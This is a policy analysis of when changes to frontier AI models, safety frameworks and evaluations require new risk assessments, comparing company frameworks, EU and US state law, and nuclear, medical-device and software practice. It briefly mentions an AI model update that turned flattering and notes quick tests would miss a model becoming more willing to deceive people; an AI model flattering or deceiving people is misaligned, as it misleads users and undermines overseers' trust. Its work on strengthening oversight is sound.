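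OpenAI disclosed one of the more controversial changes in item 11 of its list: it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The list's twelve items do not include a change to third-party testing. In the beta, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but version 2 leaves third-party testing to OpenAI's discretion.

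The unlisted change that matters most for change reviews is in a footnote. Under Version 2, a model made by shrinking, further training or compressing another model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the original was below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold. Like the exemption for a replacement in kind at a chemical plant, this footnote determines which changes can go ahead based on an earlier assessment. An auditor checking how OpenAI handles such models would need to know that the exemption exists and when it began, but the list of changes includes neither.

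### Mostly weaker commitments, and vaguer accounts of them

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those cases, the share is 70%. However, the latest revisions from Google DeepMind and Meta each strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened.

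The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If these are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Developers have been weakening old commitments while adding new ones, so whether a framework has become weaker overall depends on how much each commitment matters, which Zhu did not try to measure. Weakening a commitment can also be a correction, for instance if the original test turned out to be useless.

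On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers were therefore about as likely to leave out a weakening as a strengthening, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they did mention. The evidence for this pattern is somewhat limited. Half of the eight pairs contain four strengthenings or fewer, and the significance test treats every change as independent, although all the changes in a revision share one account and probably one set of writers. Still, the pattern is probably real, because weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs.

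Long explanations did not do much to reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, its largest revision, yet 58 of 86 material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 of its framework in a six-item list of 358 words and had the lowest rate of silent changes on that reading, 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates, but with only eight pairs the evidence is weak. California and the European Union already require developers to explain revisions, but neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu recommends.

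A redline shows changes more completely than a written summary. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all of them marked. Someone reading only the two written summaries would have missed two of the five on the strict reading. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a dropped promise, so the reader has to work out which edits matter.

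### Files replaced under the same label

Zhu also found nine cases in which a developer had replaced its framework file without changing the version label, so two copies of "version 1.1" could contain different text. Zhu detected these replacements by comparing archived copies, and has published a digital fingerprint of each file so that others can check whether they have the same one.

Eight of the nine replacements were harmless corrections, such as fixing a spelling mistake, a link or broken typesetting. The other made two material changes to Meta's Frontier AI Framework. By 28 March, Meta had replaced the version dated 3 February 2025 with one in which the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable existing ones. The new version also changed the condition under which Meta would refuse to release a model, replacing a reference to a catastrophic outcome with "a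 threat scenario".

Only one case in nine was material, but an auditor cannot know in advance which file it will be. A record of changes can also remain available after the documents it describes are gone. A second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has a list of changes covering four versions. The three older versions are no longer on the website that hosts it, so nobody outside the company can check the list against them.

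### How reliable the coding is

A Claude model did the first round of coding, following Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows and spot-checked the rest. For the main reliability checks, Claude models coded everything three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any of these runs disagreed with the earlier decisions. No other person coded the documents independently. Claude is made by Anthropic, whose own framework accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Anthropic's rates of 56% and 67% are close to the average, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but a human coder would be more convincing.

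Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. The models agreed very well about which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less about whether a change was announced. On that question, their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disputes were about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partially.

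The strict rate is therefore more reliable than the lenient one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, the strict rate barely moved from 67%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The result also depends on the unit, since the strict rate drops to 49% if a whole section of a framework counts as announced as soon as the account identifies any one change in it. It seems safe to conclude that developers' accounts leave at least half of the material changes unclear, but the 30% figure depends much more on how generously one reads the accounts.

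### Silence, intent and the auditor's baseline

Zhu does not assume that unmentioned changes were deliberately concealed. The people who write a list of changes usually know what they meant to do and describe the revision by its themes, so they may not notice smaller changes under each theme. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why changes that weaken a rule are described more vaguely. Organisations also tend to say more about what they add than about what they drop. This can happen without anyone deciding to hide anything, since the writers may just be prouder of the new parts.

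Readers also can't tell from the lack of a public announcement how a developer handled a change internally. The developer may have debated the change for weeks, assessed its risks, recorded the decision and then left it off the public list. Conversely, a company can announce a change prominently without having assessed it. Checking whether a change was assessed requires access to the internal change records.

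Zhu points out that an outside auditor who compares a developer's conduct only with its current framework accepts every earlier loosening as the baseline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, called for a comprehensive new assessment once a model had accumulated six months' worth of further training and similar improvements, or once its effective computing power had grown fourfold. Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months. The announcement gave the new schedule but did not mention the removal of the fourfold trigger. An auditor who had read only version 3.0 could find Anthropic fully compliant and never ask whether anyone had considered the effect of removing that trigger.

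An AI auditor has to establish which version of the developer's policy applied when each change was reviewed. Plant auditors rarely have this problem, because a regulator wrote their rule and the plant can't edit it. Between late February and late July 2026, Anthropic launched models on six dates, under three versions of its policy. Claude Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May, two days after version 3.3, so staff had probably done most of its testing under version 3.2.

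## Laws and company policies on when an AI change needs a new risk assessment

A US chemical plant must review almost every change to a hazardous process. The main exemption is for replacements in kind. No AI law or company policy in force in December 2026 goes that far. The AI rules require a new risk assessment only when a change is large enough, and the developer usually decides whether it is.

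The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or recall a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

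California's SB 53 is also in force. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Later rounds of training count towards the 10^26, so a model can cross the threshold gradually. The law does not cover a very capable model trained with less computing power.

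New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same wording on changes (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### Changes to a model already on the market

Before putting a model on the European market, its developer must complete a full risk assessment and give the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. After that, a change requires an update to the report if it gives the developer reasonable grounds to think this explanation "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer, if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. A near miss can also require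 an update, as can a better test that casts doubt on the old results. The developer must also state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its explanation, which lets the AI Office check for those conditions later.

A developer that deliberately makes such a change and plans to release it must complete the new assessment and the updated report before the release. Other updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time". The developer must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its internal approval, or up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim version. The developer publishes at most a summary of the report.

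In a full assessment, the developer need not repeat any part of an earlier one that is still appropriate. Between full assessments, the Code requires lighter tests, which may be automated, at "trigger points" such as reaching a certain amount of training or opening the model to a wider group of users. The developer chooses these points but must justify them in its safety framework.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run counts as the same model. Some of the launches in a company's release notes may therefore be changes to an existing model in European law, even if they have new product names. Whether they need a full assessment depends on how much has changed since the last one.

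For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, sets out the conditions for this last exemption:

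- The developer foresees no materially different way for the model to cause the risk in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

The exemption also removes the need for outside evaluators and a public summary, but the developer must still justify the comparison in its Model Report. The reference model must normally have passed a full assessment itself, which limits how much a series of "similar" models can differ from the last one fully assessed. Models released before the Code appeared in July 2025 are an exception and can serve as references without a full assessment. This probably matters little for frontier models, since new ones would easily outscore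 models that old.

The word "known" weakens the third condition, because a developer that has not looked for a difference will not know of one. Quick ability tests would not reveal, for example, that a model had become more willing to deceive people.

California's threshold is vaguer. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In that report, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators. The statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. New York's amended act takes the same approach.

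A developer could therefore adopt a very narrow definition and still comply by publishing and following it. California does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%, partly because so many commitments depended on phrases like "as appropriate".

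Under the companies' own policies, the need for a new assessment depends largely on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all of the company's publicly released models. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". An earlier system card, the test report that accompanies a launch, can count as a public analysis, so a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis.

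The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a risk threshold not addressed by an existing safeguards assessment. Its examples include frontier models for public release, significant changes in how people can use an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, since revised as version 3.1, called for an assessment at a new model's first external release. Later versions of the model needed another assessment if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

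### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a new model internally for months without selling it. An internal model may be more dangerous than a public one because it often has fewer safeguards and more access to the company's systems.

The European Code covers development and internal use as well as sale. The developer must run lighter tests throughout these stages and may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. But the Model Report is not due until the model goes on the market, so the AI Office might learn little about a model that stays inside the company.

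California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally needs no transparency report. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. New York will use the same three-month default, but its new office must agree to any other schedule. Under either law, a developer could use a model for research for ten weeks before the state learned that it existed.

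Anthropic's policy has a shorter deadline. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. If Anthropic took two months to determine this, the analysis could appear three months after staff began using the model.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers internal agents that represent a substantial advance in capability. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research.

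On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Unlike the 30-day rule, which lets staff keep using a model while others analyse it, the new rule delays one of the model's riskier uses. It might have helped with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not recognise how risky that model was when it first used it internally.

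Anthropic's announced 14-day wait should be easy to verify from dates, provided the company defines when a model is finished and which research counts. But staff could let the 14 days pass without learning anything, or find that their most important test takes three weeks. The wait also applies only to capabilities research, so employees could presumably use the model for ordinary programming sooner.

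### Changes to the framework and the tests

A developer that has signed the European Code must assess its whole framework at least every 12 months. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined. For example, a safeguard may have become much less effective, or the company may plan to train models in a very different way. The assessment must list every failure to follow the framework since the previous assessment, with the reasons for each. Any update needs a version number, a date and a list of changes that explains how and why the company made them. The company must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of its approval.

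California also requires an annual review. If a large developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the statute, the 30 days begin when the developer modifies the framework, not when it introduces a new model or safeguard. A summary in the National Law Review could suggest otherwise, because it describes a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change. New York's act has the same 30-day deadline.

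A company could therefore follow a looser policy for almost a month before the public could read it. Anthropic has promised to publish any new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. Its board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance.

These rules are much less effective for changes to the tests. A framework under the European Code needs only a "high-level description" of the developer's methods, and the details usually sit in internal documents. If staff halve the number of hours that experts spend trying to get dangerous answers out of a model, the published framework may stay the same. The Code does require developers to keep a detailed, up-to-date description of their evaluations and safeguards, give it to the AI Office on request, and keep track of key decisions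 in their risk assessments. These records could help an auditor, although the developer may keep them in scattered places until someone asks for them.

### The old fourfold trigger

Anthropic's earlier policies contained a number. They required new tests when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods:

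- growth in effective compute = growth in computing power × growth in efficiency

In an example from Anthropic's current policy, tripling both computing power and the efficiency of methods makes a ninefold increase. Doubling both would have been enough to reach the old trigger.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, also called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that the tests should give a warning while a model could still grow sixfold before becoming dangerous. The next test was due after fourfold growth at the latest, so it should have come before the model used up this buffer.

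In a review of its policy's first year, reproduced on its page of past policies, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not confidently predict such margins. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing the work of drawing out a model's full abilities.

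Other companies once used similar triggers. OpenAI's beta framework called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 no longer include these numbers.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) replaced the fourfold trigger with regular Risk Reports and separate analyses for significantly more capable models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Risk Reports go beyond system cards by assessing the company's overall risk. Anthropic revised the rules for the separate analyses in May.

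The old trigger, fourfold growth in effective compute, was mostly redundant at ordinary rates of progress and would have been most useful if AI progress accelerated sharply. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, fourfold growth takes ln 4 / ln g years. At Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold growth a year, that is about 7.6 months, so a six-monthly assessment would come first and the trigger would add nothing. Anthropic's policy defines a doubled rate of progress as 81-fold growth a year in this example. At that rate, fourfold growth would take 3.8 months, and the trigger could come two months before a report on a six-month schedule.

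The test that replaced effective compute, whether a model is "significantly more capable", covers some changes that effective compute misses, such as new tools or a clever way of using a model. But two people could easily disagree about whether a model meets that test, whereas they could calculate roughly the same effective compute from the same training records if they agreed on how to measure efficiency.

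### Four changes under six sets of rules

The table applies the rules to four hypothetical changes. A developer adds a new reward signal to the post-training of a model already on sale. It replaces a misuse filter with one meant to be equally strong. It starts internal use of a model more capable than any it sells. Finally, it shortens an evaluation procedure described only in internal documents.

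| Rules | New reward signal | Replaced misuse filter | Stronger internal model | Shortened evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Lighter tests at the developer's trigger points; full assessment before release if the change materially undermines the risk explanation | Updated description of safeguards; new assessment if the filter turns out materially weaker | Lighter tests; full assessment if they raise enough concern | Updated description of tests; framework assessment if the change materially undermines the framework |
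| California SB 53 | Public report if the developer counts the model as substantially modified | Usually nothing | Summary of any assessment to the state, normally every three months | Nothing, unless the framework also changes materially |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | As in California |
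| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable; otherwise the next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, if the change is noteworthy | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk; 14-day wait before capabilities research | No separate trigger |
| OpenAI, version 2 | New assessment if the update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | New assessment if the existing one no longer reasonably applies | Covers agents that are a substantial advance | Not a listed trigger |
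| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | New assessment if capabilities or performance rise materially | Not a listed trigger | Safety case for large-scale use at the thresholds for AI research | Not a listed trigger |

Most of these rules are circular, because a developer must assess a change if its effects are material but can't know the effects until it has assessed the change. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be minor, so under rules like these it could honestly have classed the update as too small to need a full assessment. The European Code reduces this circularity by requiring lighter tests at set points, whether or not anyone expects trouble, although a light test that didn't measure flattery would also have missed the GPT-4o problem.

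The state laws would probably not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery even if OpenAI had called the update substantial. They cover catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A transparency report could comply without mentioning flattery. The European Code is broader and includes public mental health among the risks a developer should consider.

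The internal model triggers the most definite duties, including most of the fixed deadlines in the table. The shortened evaluation triggers the fewest, which is worrying because the other thresholds depend on evaluations. If a shorter test misses a dangerous new ability, the developer will conclude in good faith that the model has not changed materially and will not assess it further. At a chemical plant, by contrast, lengthening the gap between inspections counts as a change that needs a review.

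### Thresholds without a design specification

A technician can check a replacement in kind against its design specification before fitting it. For AI models, the thresholds for a new risk assessment mostly concern the effects of a change. Whether a new checkpoint is "materially" different depends on how it behaves, and people who have seen the same test results can still disagree about which differences matter.

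The European exemption for similar models is the closest equivalent, because the developer compares the new model with a reference model that has usually passed an assessment. However, a gasket that matches its specification will almost certainly behave like the old one, while two models with equal test scores may behave very differently in situations that nobody tested. OpenAI's exemption for models derived from one below its "High" threshold relies on an even simpler comparison.

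Developers could write a more useful specification for safeguards. In its policy, Anthropic promises that its filters against chemical and biological weapons will be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. A developer could turn such a promise into a fixed standard. For example, any replacement might have to block at least as many requests in a secret test set, cover the same products and withstand the same number of hours of expert attack. The developer could then quickly install any filter that met the standard, and an auditor could repeat the comparison. The standard would still need regular updates, because a filter that matches last year's performance may not stop attackers' new methods.

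### The case for narrow and broad triggers

Narrow triggers save work. If a full assessment takes a team ten working days, a company that assessed 13 launches a year would use 130 team-days, but one that assessed a change every week would use 520, enough to keep more than two teams busy all year. Those teams could otherwise look for new risks or improve safeguards. Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval also suggests that frequent deadlines can make each assessment worse.

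Broad triggers can also delay safety fixes. Anthropic's 2024 plans for stronger safeguards included updating filters regularly, patching them quickly after someone found a way around them, and adjusting the model's instructions if a patch wasn't ready. Requiring a full assessment before every such change would leave a known weakness open while the assessment ran. The European Code largely avoids this problem, since a patch that only makes a model safer should not undermine the case for its safety. But the developer could misjudge a patch's effects, and a hurried fix can introduce a new fault. A sensible compromise would be a short test before the change and a fuller one afterwards, as in a plant's procedure for emergency changes.

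The main argument for broad triggers is that small changes add up. For example, if a company reassesses a model only after a 20% rise in some dangerous ability, and each update raises that ability by 5%, four updates raise it by about 22% (1.05^4 − 1). The fourth update triggers an assessment if staff compare each version with the last fully assessed one, but no update ever will if they compare it only with the previous version. Any rule based on material change should therefore state the baseline, and the last fully assessed version is the safer choice.

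Even a fixed baseline misses harmful combinations of changes that nobody measures, like the one OpenAI suspected in the GPT-4o update. A regular full assessment can catch some of these cases, which is a good reason to keep the six-month limits even if some reports are redundant.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written an example framework with broader triggers. Its hypothetical developer runs lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after every phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools, opening it to new teams or using it for significant internal operations. The developer carries out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and whenever the model's capabilities, behaviour or circumstances change materially. It also fully reassesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with the same exemptions as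 in the European Code. METR does not present this as an ideal policy, but using two levels of testing seems better than choosing between narrow and broad triggers. Automated tests can require few enough resources to run on most changes, which leaves experts free to concentrate on the few that look dangerous.

This approach works only while the lighter tests stay reliable. A developer should therefore give a full review to any change that weakens the tests, the trigger points or the definition of a material change, however small it looks. Such changes are probably much rarer than changes to prompts and filters, so reviewing all of them would add relatively little work.

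## Evidence from nuclear power, medical devices and software on reviewing frequent changes

Nuclear plants, makers of medical software and banks also make changes far more often than an outside authority could approve them. A US nuclear plant checks its own changes against a fixed set of questions and seeks the regulator's approval only for changes that fail. A device maker can get advance approval for a range of future updates. Many software teams have a colleague check each change and rely on being able to undo mistakes quickly.

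### Nuclear power: eight questions about a change

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a US reactor, it relies on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the calculations showing that the plant could cope with them. Under a rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change what this report describes without asking the NRC, unless the change alters the licence's technical specifications or meets one of eight criteria. According to the rule's online text, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator needs approval first for a change that would:

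- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already analysed;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions;
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction (two criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material;
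- depart from the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis.

Staff don't have to answer these questions for most changes. They first decide whether the rule applies, then do a short screening to see whether the change affects a safety-related function or the analysis behind it. They must write a full evaluation only if it does. The operator must send the NRC a summary report at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. Chemical plants have no comparable duty to report changes to OSHA.

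The NRC's published comments on guidance for the rule give the example of a plant that moves a safety calculation from a mainframe computer to a workstation. Different hardware could give different answers, so staff run the same cases on both machines. The results always agree to within 1%, which is less than the margin of error for this kind of calculation. The rule does not treat a change as a departure from the old method if the results are "essentially the same", so the operator can go ahead. If the workstation had given noticeably more optimistic results, the operator would have needed approval. The staff could settle the question because they had an old answer to compare with and knew how much error to expect.

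Nuclear inspectors sample changes that never got a full evaluation. Under the NRC (2006) procedure, they looked at 15 to 21 items per site, depending on the number of reactors. Five to seven were full evaluations, and the rest were changes that staff had exempted at an earlier stage. A later NRC procedure required at least 18 items of any kind and allowed 86 to 106 hours. Sampling exempted changes is a useful precedent because wrong exemptions are otherwise hard to find.

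The NRC has published results for five years of these inspections in NRC's *Inspection Procedure Assessment Summary and Outline of Proposed Changes* (2019).

| Year | Items sampled | Findings | Findings per 100 items | Hours per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 797 | 22 | 2.8 | 6.1 |
| 2014 | 658 | 11 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| 2015 | 680 | 29 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 2016 | 780 | 26 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 2017 | 461 | 6 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

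Inspectors made 94 findings in 3,376 items, and none was above the lowest severity level. If the items had been a random sample, this would suggest with 95% confidence that fewer than about one change in 1,100 had a more serious problem. But inspectors don't choose items at random, and they can report only what they recognise in about six hours.

The fall in 2017 shows how much the result depends on those hours. In December 2016 the NRC had cut the inspection from two weeks to one and moved physical modifications to a different inspection. Inspectors made six findings from 461 items in 2017, compared with about 14 expected at the average rate of the previous four years. The NRC's regional staff attributed the drop to the shorter time, though the different mix of items may also have contributed. Rates already varied by region before the cut. In 2013, inspectors made 5.8 findings per 100 items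 in the Midwest and 0.3 in the Northeast. Midwestern plants may have been somewhat worse, but differences between inspectors probably explain part of the nineteenfold gap.

The NRC has since reduced this work further. Its *Comprehensive Engineering Team Inspection* describes a four-yearly inspection that took about 420 hours per site and covered a range of engineering work. Since July 2026, its *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026) has called for a smaller team to visit every three years for 175 to 210 hours. Inspecting reviews under 50.59 is now optional, with five hours budgeted for each. Three of the NRC's five example inspection plans include one such review, and two include none.

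Inspectors can still ask for a list of every exemption, screening and evaluation from the past four years, and for separate lists of modifications, revised calculations and altered equipment settings. Comparing the lists might reveal a modification that nobody had screened.

The Department of Energy's nuclear sites have a parallel process, still named after the "unreviewed safety question" (USQ), a test that was part of the NRC's rule before its 1999 revision (Federal Register, 1999). EFCOG's *Comprehensive USQ Process Assessments*, guidance from the sites' contractors, suggests checking a smaller percentage of decisions at a facility that makes 200 a year than at one that makes only a few. This makes sense because a sample's precision depends mainly on how many items it contains and much less on what share of the total they represent.

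In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting operators use estimates of the probability of a serious accident to show that a change adds little risk, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Operators could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods. The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final rule ready for the commission's review around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

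### Medical devices: approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software that uses AI to read scans. A significant modification has traditionally needed a new application. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future modifications in its first application and can later make them without applying again. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the plan contains a description of the modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The plan does not permit new intended uses, autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that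 the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

A well-documented example is IMVARIA's Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, version 2 falls back on version 1.

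IMVARIA's plan set the conditions for this update in advance. The new version had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and correctly clearing more than 80% of those without it (specificity). It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that the largest plausible drop in either figure had to be less than ten percentage points.

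*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the reported totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. That is too few to show that version 2 is better, but it was enough for version 2 to pass. The plausible range for the change in sensitivity was from a 1.2-point loss to a 9.1-point gain.

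Several of the paper's authors work for IMVARIA. A ten-point margin is generous for a test that finds fewer than half of the patients with the disease. Reusing the same patients made the comparison more precise, but if the company does this for every update, it could gradually favour changes that happen to suit those 300 people. The plan does compare the update with the version the FDA authorised, which limits how far small losses can add up over several updates.

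The FDA does most of its checking before it authorises a plan. Afterwards the manufacturer has to document its changes in its quality system, which FDA inspectors can examine. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists these duties among the subjects of the FDA's August 2025 guidance. An inspector can check whether an update was on the plan's list of changes, whether the manufacturer ran the promised tests and whether the results met the limits. Checking these points is much easier than judging from scratch whether a change was safe, because the manufacturer agreed the limits before anyone knew the results.

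Few AI medical devices have predetermined change control plans, although the counts conflict. A *JAMA Health Forum* study, described in Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 among the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 22 radiology devices cleared with plans in 2025. The last two counts total 50 plans in two years, more than the first study found in three. Inconsistent FDA records may explain the conflict, since the radiology study found that the agency's database and its summaries of individual devices disagreed for nine of the 34 devices with plans.

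The *JAMA Health Forum* study also found that manufacturers reported a list of modifications for 90% of their plans, a protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. In radiology, most planned modifications involve retraining on new data, working with more types of equipment or improving the algorithm. None of the public summaries in the radiology study described continuous monitoring of performance, or a preset level of decline at which the manufacturer would retrain the model. The full plans may cover both, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

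These studies rely on counts of plans and on summaries, so they can't show how often an update made under a plan goes wrong. The FDA's adverse event database would not reveal much either because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual loss of performance is not a reportable event. The closest evidence is on a different route, in which manufacturers file a supplement to an existing approval. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes studies that linked such supplements to a 30% higher risk of recall. Devices that change often may be riskier for other reasons, so this link is only weak evidence that the changes themselves add risk.

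The plans have also had little testing on anything like a frontier model. Most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on such devices suggests repeating benchmark tests after a modification. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when a language model has graded the candidate updates and chosen one. The article proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any such update. AI developers face the same question about evidence when one model supervises another's training.

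### Software: peer review or an approval board

Commercial software changes much more often. British financial firms each made an average of 35,000 changes to their live systems in 2019, or nearly 100 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Many companies send at least their larger changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the code.

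The alternative is to review changes within the team. Suppose a programmer at a bank changes the code that calculates overdraft interest. A colleague reads and approves the change, and automatic tests compare the code's results with correct answers for sample accounts. The bank then installs the new code on a few servers. If errors increase, the bank restores the old code within minutes.

For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA, a research group now at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or with software teams. It found no evidence that formal approval by a board or senior manager was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. In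 *Streamlining change approval*, it currently recommends peer review and automatic tests for individual changes, with boards working on coordination and on improving the process.

The finding has been influential, but it rests on a coarse measure of failure. DORA defines the change failure rate as the share of releases that degrade the service and then need a repair. Instead of using company records, DORA asked respondents to estimate the rate for their main application by choosing one of six bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%. A team that cut its failure rate from 14% to 2% would have stayed in the same band. Three of DORA's four performance groups had a median in that band, so the survey could easily have missed a useful effect of approval boards.

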